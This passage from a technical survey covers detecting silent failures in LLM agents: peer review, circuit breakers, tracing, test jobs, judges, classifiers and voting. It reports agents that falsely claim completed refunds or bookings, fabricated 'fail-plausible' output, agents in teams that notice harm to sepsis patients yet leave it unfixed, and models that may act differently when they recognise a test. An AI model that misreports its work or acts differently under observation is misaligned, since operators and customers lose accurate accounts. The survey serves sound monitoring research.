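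This design assumes that the caller notices something wrong. ZooKeeper's clients knew that their writes had failed, but the shop's manager receives a total that looks normal. Huang and colleagues describe requests that seem to succeed because an intermediate layer has accepted them, although the component behind it has failed. An agent's email tool can similarly report success once a message enters a queue.

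### Routing work away from a weakened agent

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses gray failures in networks of agents that pass tasks to one another. An agent may still answer promptly and in the right format after its ability has declined. A single wrong answer isn't enough to show the decline, since healthy agents also make mistakes.

The MeshHeal system reviews each agent's contribution before another agent uses it. A neighbouring agent with the relevant ability scores the work three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median. If the score is low or the three scores differ widely, the system sends the work to two reviewers, who discuss it. If their average score is 0.40 or less, the system replaces the work with a correction.

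The system also uses the scores to help decide which agents get future tasks. It calculates how far each agent's score falls below the average of its healthy neighbours on the same type of work, then averages the last eight shortfalls. It subtracts the typical shortfall from this average and divides the difference by a measure of normal variation among the neighbours. For example, if an agent scores 0.35 below its neighbours on average, the typical shortfall is 0 and normal variation is 0.10, the result is 3.5. The system isolates an agent after two consecutive results of 2 or more, so this one would stop receiving ordinary tasks if its next result were also 2 or more.

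In the main experiment, six agents answered reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, each of which required at least two agents. To simulate a gray failure, the researchers replaced gpt-oss-120B in two of the agents with a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model from Meta. The table compares MeshHeal with three of the other systems they tested.

| System | Right answers with two weakened agents | Tokens per task |
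|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and a vote) | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| RAPS (routing by reputation) | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AutoGen (one central manager) | 42.4% | 15,000 |

AutoGen scored low partly because one of the weakened agents was its manager, which took part in every task. MeshHeal's advantage over Symphony is clearer in token use than in accuracy. In a second experiment, where agents weakened and recovered at different times, the two systems were almost equally accurate (81.2% and 80.6%), but MeshHeal used less than half as many tokens.

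In that experiment, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one weakened agent and 12 to isolate the other. An isolated agent does no ordinary work that could show it has recovered, so MeshHeal occasionally sends it a real task and has other agents review the result. The two agents returned to normal work about 45 tasks after their models had recovered.

Comparing each agent with its neighbours prevented false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed threshold isolated all four healthy agents along with the two weakened ones, while MeshHeal's rule isolated only the weakened ones. But the comparison works only if most neighbours are healthy. If a tool update lowers every agent's score from 0.85 to 0.50, no agent falls behind the others, and the rule detects nothing. An operator also needs a fixed minimum score to catch a shift that affects every agent. The scores also depend on the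 reviewers' judgment, and the reviewers could all approve the shop's total if they saw the same short list.

The simulated failures were also severe. In one check, healthy agents averaged a review score of 0.89 and weakened agents averaged 0.08. MeshHeal found both weakened agents in a milder test that used a 4-billion-parameter model as the replacement. But an agent that mishandles one request in 20 would be much harder to find.

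### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a piece of software that stops calls to a component that keeps failing. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version for agents' tools and credits the pattern to Nygard (2007). The breaker has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through as normal.
- **Open:** the tool has failed, so the harness sends calls elsewhere.
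- **Half-open:** after a waiting period, the harness sends one trial call. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

This takes the decision to retry away from the model. It also protects a recovering tool, because the harness increases the number of calls gradually.

A circuit breaker trips only on failures it can detect, so it would count the order service's short list as a success and stay closed. Response time can also be misleading, since a tool that fails immediately responds very quickly. *ResonAct* (2026), a monitoring system for teams of agents, therefore uses response time and failure rate together.

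A circuit breaker for agents can count failed checks as well as errors. Suppose 2% of the shop's runs normally fail a check on the number of records, and the breaker opens after three failures in 20 runs. The chance of at least three failures in 20 independent runs is normally about 0.7%, but it rises to 96% if an update raises the failure rate to 30%. Once the breaker opens, the harness can send the work to a person until a trial run passes.

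An open breaker can hide why it opened. In one of Wu's incidents, a breaker cut off the main model provider, and the harness switched to another whose free quota other jobs had already used up. The second provider's error message included this explanation, but three components in turn discarded part of the message. For two days, the operator saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A breaker should report when and why it opened, and the harness should include the original cause with any later error.

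### Tracing

A trace records the path of one request through a system as a series of timed operations called spans. Engineers use traces to find the component that caused a delay or an error. In many conventional systems, similar requests follow similar paths, so an unusual path may signal a problem.

Agents' paths vary more from run to run than those in conventional distributed systems. Ma and colleagues ran 12 teams of agents at least 20 times each and compared pairs of runs. On average, the number of connections between agents that appeared in both runs was 0.86 of the number that appeared in either, so mostly the same agents exchanged messages each time. A similar measure for the sequence of those exchanges averaged only 0.65. A monitor that raised an alarm at every new sequence would therefore interrupt many good runs. It is more useful to check for required steps, such as whether the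 agent asked for the number of orders before it reported a total.

Gosmar and colleagues point out that tracing systems export a span only after an operation finishes, and may discard some spans to save space. A missing span can therefore mean that the agent is stuck, that it did nothing, or that the system dropped the record.

Traces contain information that the final answer lacks. In one failure that Ma and colleagues describe, a team found the right answer but repeatedly rejected it and never finished. The researchers warn that a judge who sees only the messages, without timing information, may count such a run as a success.

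A complete trace still doesn't make the cause of a failure obvious. Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step as the cause, without reading the run, matched the human or automatic labels in 67–96% of the cases they examined. On only the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, this rule was close to chance. A tool that seems good at finding causes may therefore have learned only which steps are usually labeled as the cause.

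The trace of the shop's run shows one request, 100 records and a correct addition, so nothing in it would prompt an engineer to check the total. An engineer who already suspected the total could find the fault in minutes.

### Test jobs with known answers

Operators can also send a system a test request with a known answer and check the response. Unlike a heartbeat, this shows whether the output is right.

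The shop could ask its agent every night for the total value of a past month's orders. Suppose its accounts show that last March had 463 orders worth $23,150. On the first night after the update, the agent would report about $5,000 for March, and the shop would know that something had changed. The test has to use the live order service, since a recorded response from before the update would still give the right total. The month also has to have enough orders, because the agent would still report the right total for a month with only 80.

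A test job reveals a shift only if the shift affects it. Suppose an update makes the agent fail on 5% of its job types, and the operator draws 20 test jobs independently and at random from all types. Each job has a 95% chance of missing the affected types, so the chance that at least one catches the shift is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The operator needs 59 test jobs for a 95% chance of catching the problem, assuming the agent always fails on the affected types. If it fails on them only 40% of the time, each test job has a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and 20 jobs have about a 33% chance of catching it.

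If the agent always fails on affected job types, repeating the same 20 jobs every night keeps the chance of detecting the failure at 64%, because a set with no affected jobs on Monday will have none on Tuesday. Using 20 new jobs each night raises the chance to 87% after two nights and 95% after three.

Test jobs also become outdated as the real work changes. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and a year later 30% of its orders are in foreign currencies. A test set from before the expansion contains none of these orders, so it cannot catch a fault in the currency conversion. The shop should keep adding recent jobs to the test set, once a person has confirmed the answers.

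An operator should rerun the tests whenever a model or tool changes. Regularly scheduled reruns are also necessary because a provider may change a service without telling anyone, as happened to the shop.

Test jobs can raise false alarms. An agent that normally fails one job in 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 tests, even if nothing has changed. The operator can choose jobs that the agent has reliably solved before, or raise an alarm only when it fails more tests than usual. Test jobs must not place real orders or send real emails. They should also look like ordinary work, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

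| Design | What it detects in a distributed system | What it assumes | Does this hold for agents? | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A crash | A failed program goes quiet | Only for crashes | A heartbeat with a separate report on progress |
| Watchdog timer | A program that hangs | Normal work finishes within a known time | Often not | Limits on steps and cost as well as time |
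| Failure detector with a level of suspicion | A probable crash | Past timing predicts future timing | Only until the model, tools or tasks change | A score for each type of task, recalibrated after updates |
| Reports from callers | A gray failure | Callers notice the problem | For errors, but not for plausible answers | Reports of tool errors even when the agent recovers |
| Comparison with peers | A component that does worse than similar ones | Most peers are healthy | Not if a shift affects them all | Peer comparison plus a fixed minimum score |
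| Circuit breaker | A component that keeps failing | Failures produce errors | Not for wrong data | A breaker that also counts failed checks |
| Tracing | Where a request slowed down or failed | Similar requests take similar paths | Partly, since the order of steps varies | A check for required steps, and a record for diagnosis |
| Test jobs | Wrong output | Test jobs resemble real work | Only if someone keeps them up to date | New jobs from recent work, rerun after every update |

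### Eight weeks of silent failures

In Wu's study, an assistant that used several of these designs together still failed silently. By the end of the study, it had circuit breakers, watchdogs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. In each of the 22 incidents, which date from 9 April to 2 June 2026, the system failed while its automated indicators showed nothing wrong. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

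A person noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures and made remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". The list leaves out every fault that the tests caught before it became a silent failure, so it doesn't measure how useful the tests were. But it shows that a user can notice problems that thousands of tests miss. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, without working on the code.

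How long a failure stayed silent depended less on code complexity than on whether anything monitored that part of the system. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup to an external disk. A watchdog script stopped working and stayed off for seven days because nothing monitored it. During a nine-hour outage of the component that delivers messages, three alarms failed: a filter blocked all alerts during quiet hours, a program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the component it monitors.

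Four of the incidents are what Wu calls "fail-plausible" failures, in which a system turns an internal error into believable false output. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", described earlier, began when one malformed character in text from the web cut a request short. This produced errors that a later model treated as research notes. Wu considers this type worse than a gray failure because the user is falsely reassured as well as not warned.

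An alert can itself cause such a failure. In another incident, the assistant stored a system alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the user to change the computer's security settings. Alerts therefore need to reach people through a channel that does not feed into the model's input.

Existing checks did not fully prevent any of the 15 incidents in Wu's audit. In 12, nobody had thought to check the property that failed, so more checks of the same kinds would not have helped.

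Wu's practice of breaking parts of the system on purpose tests whether anyone finds out about a fault, whereas fault injection usually tests whether the agent copes with it. In one exercise, the operators tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten based on past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The guards did not catch all 16 until the operators added new ones. The shop could test its alarm by shortening a list of orders in a copy of the system and checking that the right person receives a message. Checking only for a line in a log would miss faults in the later steps of the alarm.

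The study, like the audit, relies on one operator's account of one system. Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and classify the incidents, and it drafted the paper. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. The data exclude failures that nobody had discovered by the end of the study, so some delays may have been longer than 60 days.

Half an hour of reading a week may be enough to check a personal assistant's work, but a company whose agents finish 5,000 tasks a day can read only a small sample of the results. If 10 of the 5,000 results are silently wrong, a person who reads 50 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them.

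## Can other models catch what an agent does not report?

If ten of 5,000 results are silent failures, a person who reads 50 will probably miss all ten, but a second language model can read every result. Developers often use such a model, called a judge, to decide whether an agent's run succeeded. They can also train a small classifier on earlier runs, or give the same task to several agents and compare the answers. These methods don't help when the second model has the same incomplete evidence as the agent and reaches the same conclusion, so their usefulness depends largely on how often that happens.

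### Judges and confident endings

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how well judges detect false success. It uses 9,876 runs of a customer-service benchmark in which agents built on eight families of models dealt with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, meaning that the final database didn't match the correct one. Advani used search patterns to sort the failed runs by the agent's last message. A run was a false success if the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as processing a refund, and an honest failure if it admitted that it couldn't help or passed the customer to a person. A human reader agreed with this sorting on 91.5% of 200 runs.

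| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system, which may have made false claims harder to sustain. But telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways too. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to include arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks that it had.

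The study also covers 1,879 failed runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, and it recorded "success" in 75.8% of these runs. This figure doesn't cover all failures, because Advani left out runs that ended without a record and agent designs that never record "fail".

Five models then judged a sample of the customer-service runs. They classified each run by whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence rating. AUROC measures how well a judge's ratings separate false successes from true ones. Across five prompts, the highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. With the message, it scored 0.58. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help.

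Judges relied heavily on how the conversation ended. Advani also compared their ratings of false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would rate them alike and score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning they usually rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed. Such a judge mostly flags agents that have already reported a problem.

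The judges' results on AppWorld are weaker evidence than they appear. No judge scored above 0.54, which Advani counts as another failure. But every run in the sample had failed, and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right every time and still scored 0.5.

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may catch more failures. But even a better model can't use information that is missing from the log. In the tests of SilentGuard, a judge's verdicts became useful only when it was given the results of extra queries. When an agent claims to have made a booking, checking the database for it makes a judge unnecessary.

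### Classifiers on new tasks, models and domains

Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. Advani's classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to rare ones, and learn which accompany false success. The table shows their AUROC on customer-service runs by how far the test runs differed from the training runs.

| What was new in the test | Linear classifier | Decision trees |
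|---|---|---|
| Only the individual runs | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The family of models | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on new tasks, at 0.83.

An operator could therefore probably keep the classifier for a while after upgrading the agent's model, but not after moving the agent to a new kind of work. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the linear classifier recovered to 0.83, while the decision trees got worse. About one airline or retail run in ten was a false success, so someone would have to check around 1,000 runs to find 100 false successes. Time also matters, since a classifier trained on runs of 2024 models from an older version of the benchmark scored 0.73 on the newer one.

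Advani's labelling could have made the task too easy. Every false success contains a phrase that claims completion, because the search patterns matched such phrases, whereas a true success needs only a correct database. A classifier could do better just by detecting these phrases. The effect seems small, since removing the 30 most useful terms lowered the AUROC by 0.001, and a classifier that never saw the last message still reached 0.92.

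Advani also points to AppWorld, where the labels do not depend on wording and a classifier reached 0.95 from the sequence of tool calls alone. But it separated false successes from honest failures, which an operator can do by reading the status the agent recorded. The result doesn't show whether the classifier could separate false successes from true ones.

Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for people to review. Reviewing the 10% of customer-service runs with the highest scores catches 72% of the false successes, and about half of the reviewed runs are real failures. The best judge caught only 13% at the same review rate. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the reported percentages imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch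 at most 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a better comparison. The classifier is also much faster, taking about a millisecond per run compared with four seconds for a judge.

### Distance from successful runs

An operator who has no labelled failures can compare new runs with successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif, who warned that run length can pass for skill at detection, tested a detector of this kind on the agent's hidden states. Just before each step *t*, it measures how far the state lies from the average of successful runs:

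zₜ = √[ (1/d) × Σᵢ ((hₜᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ],

where *hₜᵢ* is the *i*-th of the *d* numbers in the hidden state, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of that number in successful runs. If every number lies two standard deviations from its mean, *zₜ* is 2. The score of a run is its largest *zₜ*.

The researchers tested this on 660 customer-service runs by agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, of which only 64 succeeded.

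| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of hidden states | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked almost as well as reading the model's hidden states. With the effect of transcript length removed, the hidden states scored 0.68. The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so its verdicts were nearly useless.

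The text detector's score depended on who wrote the customer's side of the conversation. On another set of runs, it scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when an open model did, with the same agent in both cases. A monitor that reads text may therefore stop working if customers start to write differently.

Many failures in this collection end with the agent handing the task to a person, so they count as honest failures here. When Naagarajan and Streif dropped all runs with a tool error, to leave only failures with no visible sign, the score of the hidden states fell to 0.62 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). That score may also partly reflect how hard each task is, since earlier work found that hidden-state probes did little better than chance when comparing runs of the same task. Companies that rent a commercial model usually can't read its hidden states.

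### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails silently in 30 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 80% of these failures but also flags 10% of the good runs. It correctly flags 24 failures and wrongly flags 97 good runs, so only about one in five of its alarms is real.

| Silent failures per 1,000 runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
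|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | about 1 | 100 | 0.8% |

Naagarajan and Streif report similar figures for their detector. When it flags 10% of good runs, 25% of its alarms are real if one run in 20 fails, and 6% are real if one in 100 fails. They conclude that the detector should rank runs for human review and not replace that review.

Alarms that are mostly false can still be worth checking. If a review costs $50 and a wrong result costs the shop $500, reviewing pays as long as more than one alarm in ten is real and the reviewer finds the mistake in time. With 30 failures per 1,000 runs, the shop spends $6,050 on reviews and avoids $12,000 of damage. With 10 failures, it spends $5,350 and avoids only $4,000. Improving an agent can therefore make its monitor cost more than it saves, unless the operator also raises the alarm threshold.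 In the 10-failure case, a stricter monitor that catches half the failures and flags 1% of good runs would raise about 15 alarms, five of them real. Reviewing them would cost about $750 and avoid $2,500 of damage.

These numbers are also a reason not to let the monitor stop runs by itself, since it would interrupt four good runs for every bad one. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in four out of five alarms may also start to skim them, including the real ones, much as the staff at Knight Capital ignored their emails.

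### Votes and shared errors

An operator can avoid judging a run at all by giving the task to several agents and taking the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. In the worst case, agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer, and the majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

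This no longer holds if the agents share misleading evidence, such as the shop's short list. Even an occasional shared error removes much of the benefit. Suppose a short list misleads every agent in 4% of runs, and in the remaining runs each agent is independently wrong 6.25% of the time. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong in 5.1% of runs. Adding more agents cannot bring the majority's error rate below 4%.

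Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. Engineers hoped that independent teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project.

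Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. The researchers concluded that engineers should use the method with care and include shared errors in their calculations.

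Testing can't easily establish that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

Language models share errors too, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.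 An operator who buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

Shared errors also weaken judges. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the agent marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to them.

A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) turns the correlation between errors into an effective number of voters:

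N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote does not identify which model is right.

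The closest case to the shop's appears in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), where three models read retrieved evidence and voted on how real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time. The study attributes the shared errors mainly to evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

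Voting can work well when wrong answers differ. If four of ten agents solve an arithmetic problem correctly and the other six each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins with only 40% of the votes. But if the agents are adding up an incomplete list, every agent that adds carefully gets the same wrong total of $5,000.

An operator can also run several agents and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a problem, instead of taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that used two programs this way, without having to work out which one was right. On the Airbus A310, if the outputs of the two programs for the slats and flaps differed by too much, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

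Three agents could likewise release a total only if they all agree. With independent errors of 10% each, they would release a wrong total in at most one of 1,000 runs but withhold the total in about 270. At the shop's costs of $500 for a wrong total and $50 for a missing one, this averages $14 per run, the same as a majority vote. If a missing total cost less, unanimity would be better. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) chooses voting thresholds from the measured votes of 28 models, accounting for the costs and the models' tendency to err on the same cases.

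No threshold can catch an error that all the agents share. To catch one, the agents need different evidence more than different models. If one agent totals the orders and another totals the receipts at the payment provider, a cap on the order service misleads only the first.

### Proposals for agents that vote

*The Six Sigma Agent* divides a task into small steps and has five agents attempt each one. If the vote is close, it adds more agents, up to 13. It treats wrong answers as crash faults. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million steps from agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that agents rarely agree on the same wrong answer.

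The paper measures a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families and considers this harmless. Its own upper limit for correlated errors is

P ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p,

where *p* is one agent's error rate and *P_ind* is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent. With *ρ* = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. To guarantee 3.4 per million with 13 agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper states that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by its own formula 11 fully independent agents would already make 5.8 errors per million. To show by testing that the rate is as low as 3.4 per million, a developer would need about 880,000 steps without a single error.

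*The Six Sigma Agent* concedes that voting can't correct an error all agents share. Its extra agents wouldn't help the shop either, because they join only when the first five disagree.

Other researchers have adapted Byzantine fault tolerance, which needs more than three nodes for every faulty one when the nodes must agree by exchanging messages. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report correct group answers even when six of seven agents are Byzantine. Their system gives more weight to confident agents, either asking each agent for its confidence or estimating it with a probe on the agent's hidden states. With the probe, the group was right on every question.

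But the six "Byzantine" agents were only weaker models that answered as well as they could, and the researchers picked the ten questions for each dataset so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. The test therefore shows that the system can often recognise the better model. It doesn't contradict the classical limit, which covers nodes that lie. The system was much less reliable without the probe. When all agents could communicate and stated their own confidence, the group was right on only three of the ten safety questions.

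Lee and colleagues tested the effect of a lying agent by having one of seven agents always claim full confidence in its answer. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% under the confidence-weighted system. In their own method, each agent scores the others' answers itself, ignores up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer. After six rounds, average accuracy was 69.5%, the same as at the start.

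The method seems better at limiting the harm from discussion than at improving answers. In another test, four agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversarial ones on math competition problems. All four solved every problem alone, so a plain vote before discussion would always have been right. After six rounds, the majority was right on 93% of the problems, compared with 10% under the confidence-weighted system. With seven agents, six rounds take 91 model calls per question.

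Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours. They tested only questions that agents answer in one turn without tools.

### Teams that check less

Adding agents can also reduce checking if each one leaves it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running the same model. In each team, a manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the work. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to recognise at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers chose these targets so that no program could meet both, then looked at which one the agents favoured.

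The teams' programs recognised a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

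To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work, and some noticed the harm but left it to others or explained it away. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the gap shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the news recommender.

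Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

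The shop could have the same problem if one agent fetched the orders, another added them up and a third wrote the report. Each could do its part correctly, and reviewers who each checked one part would approve all three, but the report would still give a total of $5,000. To prevent this, the shop would have to make one agent responsible for confirming that the total covers every order, let it query the order service and the payment provider directly, and give it the authority to withhold the report.

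## What should happen after an agent reports failure?

An agent that withholds a doubtful total usually fails safely, because it has changed nothing and a person can work out the figure later. Stopping is harder once an agent has started to move money, edit records or send messages, because the shop then has to deal with a half-finished job as well as the original fault.

### Stopping is not always safe

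Suppose a customer returns some furniture, and an agent has to refund $2,000, mark the return as settled in the shop's records and email the customer. If the agent halts after the refund, the records still show an unpaid return, and the next agent or employee who reads them may pay the customer again. If it sends the email first and then halts, the customer has a confirmation of a refund that never happened, and the shop can't unsend it. For some services, stopping is itself harmful. An agent that controls the cooling in a food warehouse can't just halt when a sensor gives odd readings, because the food would spoil.

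An agent that stops outright starts no further actions and leaves everything as it is. An agent that moves to a safe state first takes a few more actions, such as putting the return on hold so that nobody else pays it. The safe state depends on the service. The railway signals around Gothenburg could turn red because a train can wait, but an Airbus can't stop in flight, so its crew had to take over.

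An agent can also continue with reduced powers, for example by preparing refunds that a person then sends. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes this for agents that repair online services. The agent can request only seven kinds of action, and a small program checks each request before the action runs.

The remaining option is to hand the task to a person. This works only if somebody is on duty and can see what the agent has already done, so the harness needs a default for when nobody answers. For the refund, a sensible default is to leave the return on hold.

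### A refund just before a crash

Suppose the harness crashes at the worst moment, after the payment provider has paid the refund but before the reply arrives. A careful harness would recover as follows:

1. Before sending the request, the harness saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's history and progress to which it can return. It also stores the details of the refund and a unique key for it.
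2. The harness sends the request with the key. The provider pays $2,000, and the harness crashes.
3. After a restart, the harness loads the checkpoint. The restored history contains no refund, so an agent that relied on it would issue another. The provider might accept this, since two refunds of $2,000 are still less than the $6,000 the customer paid.
4. The harness finds a stored request without a reply and marks its outcome as unknown. It repeats the request with the same key. The provider recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.
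5. The harness adds this result to the agent's history. The agent then settles the return and emails the customer.

The key is called an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe, advises users of the older version of its API to retry with the same key and details within 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, so a retry could pay the refund twice. The shop should then look up the refund and, if it still can't tell what happened, ask Stripe.

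Checking whether the refund exists before repeating it works if only the reply was lost, but the original request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't settle this case without a known limit on how long a request can take. As with the shop's two identical months, the agent can't tell two situations apart, because an empty list of refunds looks the same whether the provider never received the request or will process it later. An agent that always completes the refund in the first situation must eventually resend the request. It will then also resend it in the second, where both requests can go through.

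Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request itself was late, they duplicated an action in 56% of runs. Waiting before checking helped if the delay was short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 16% of runs still had duplicates after an hour's wait.

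When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs without any change to the models. Automatic retries without this protection reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a shop relying on that report would not have known to look for a second payment.

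### When the model rewrites its request

An ordinary program can repeat a request exactly, but a model that resumes from a checkpoint writes the request again from scratch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that made a bank transfer just before a crash. After the restart, the agent generated a new reference number, so the bank treated the repeated transfer as a separate one. This happened in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one.

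Calculating the key from the request doesn't necessarily help. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time interval),

where a hash turns its input into a short code that changes if the input changes. If the model gives the reason for the refund as "damaged table" the first time and "table arrived damaged" the second, the keys differ and the provider pays twice. Even an identical request gets a new key if the harness recalculates the key in the next time interval.

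Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and override any new key from the model. The harness then has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same refund. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead has the tool calculate the key from selected fields, which can leave out free text such as the reason. With too few fields, however, the tool can treat separate refunds as one. If the key covers only the customer and the amount, and a customer returns two $2,000 tables on one day, the tool answers the second request with the first result and never pays the second refund. Including a number for each return in the key prevents both duplicate and missed refunds.

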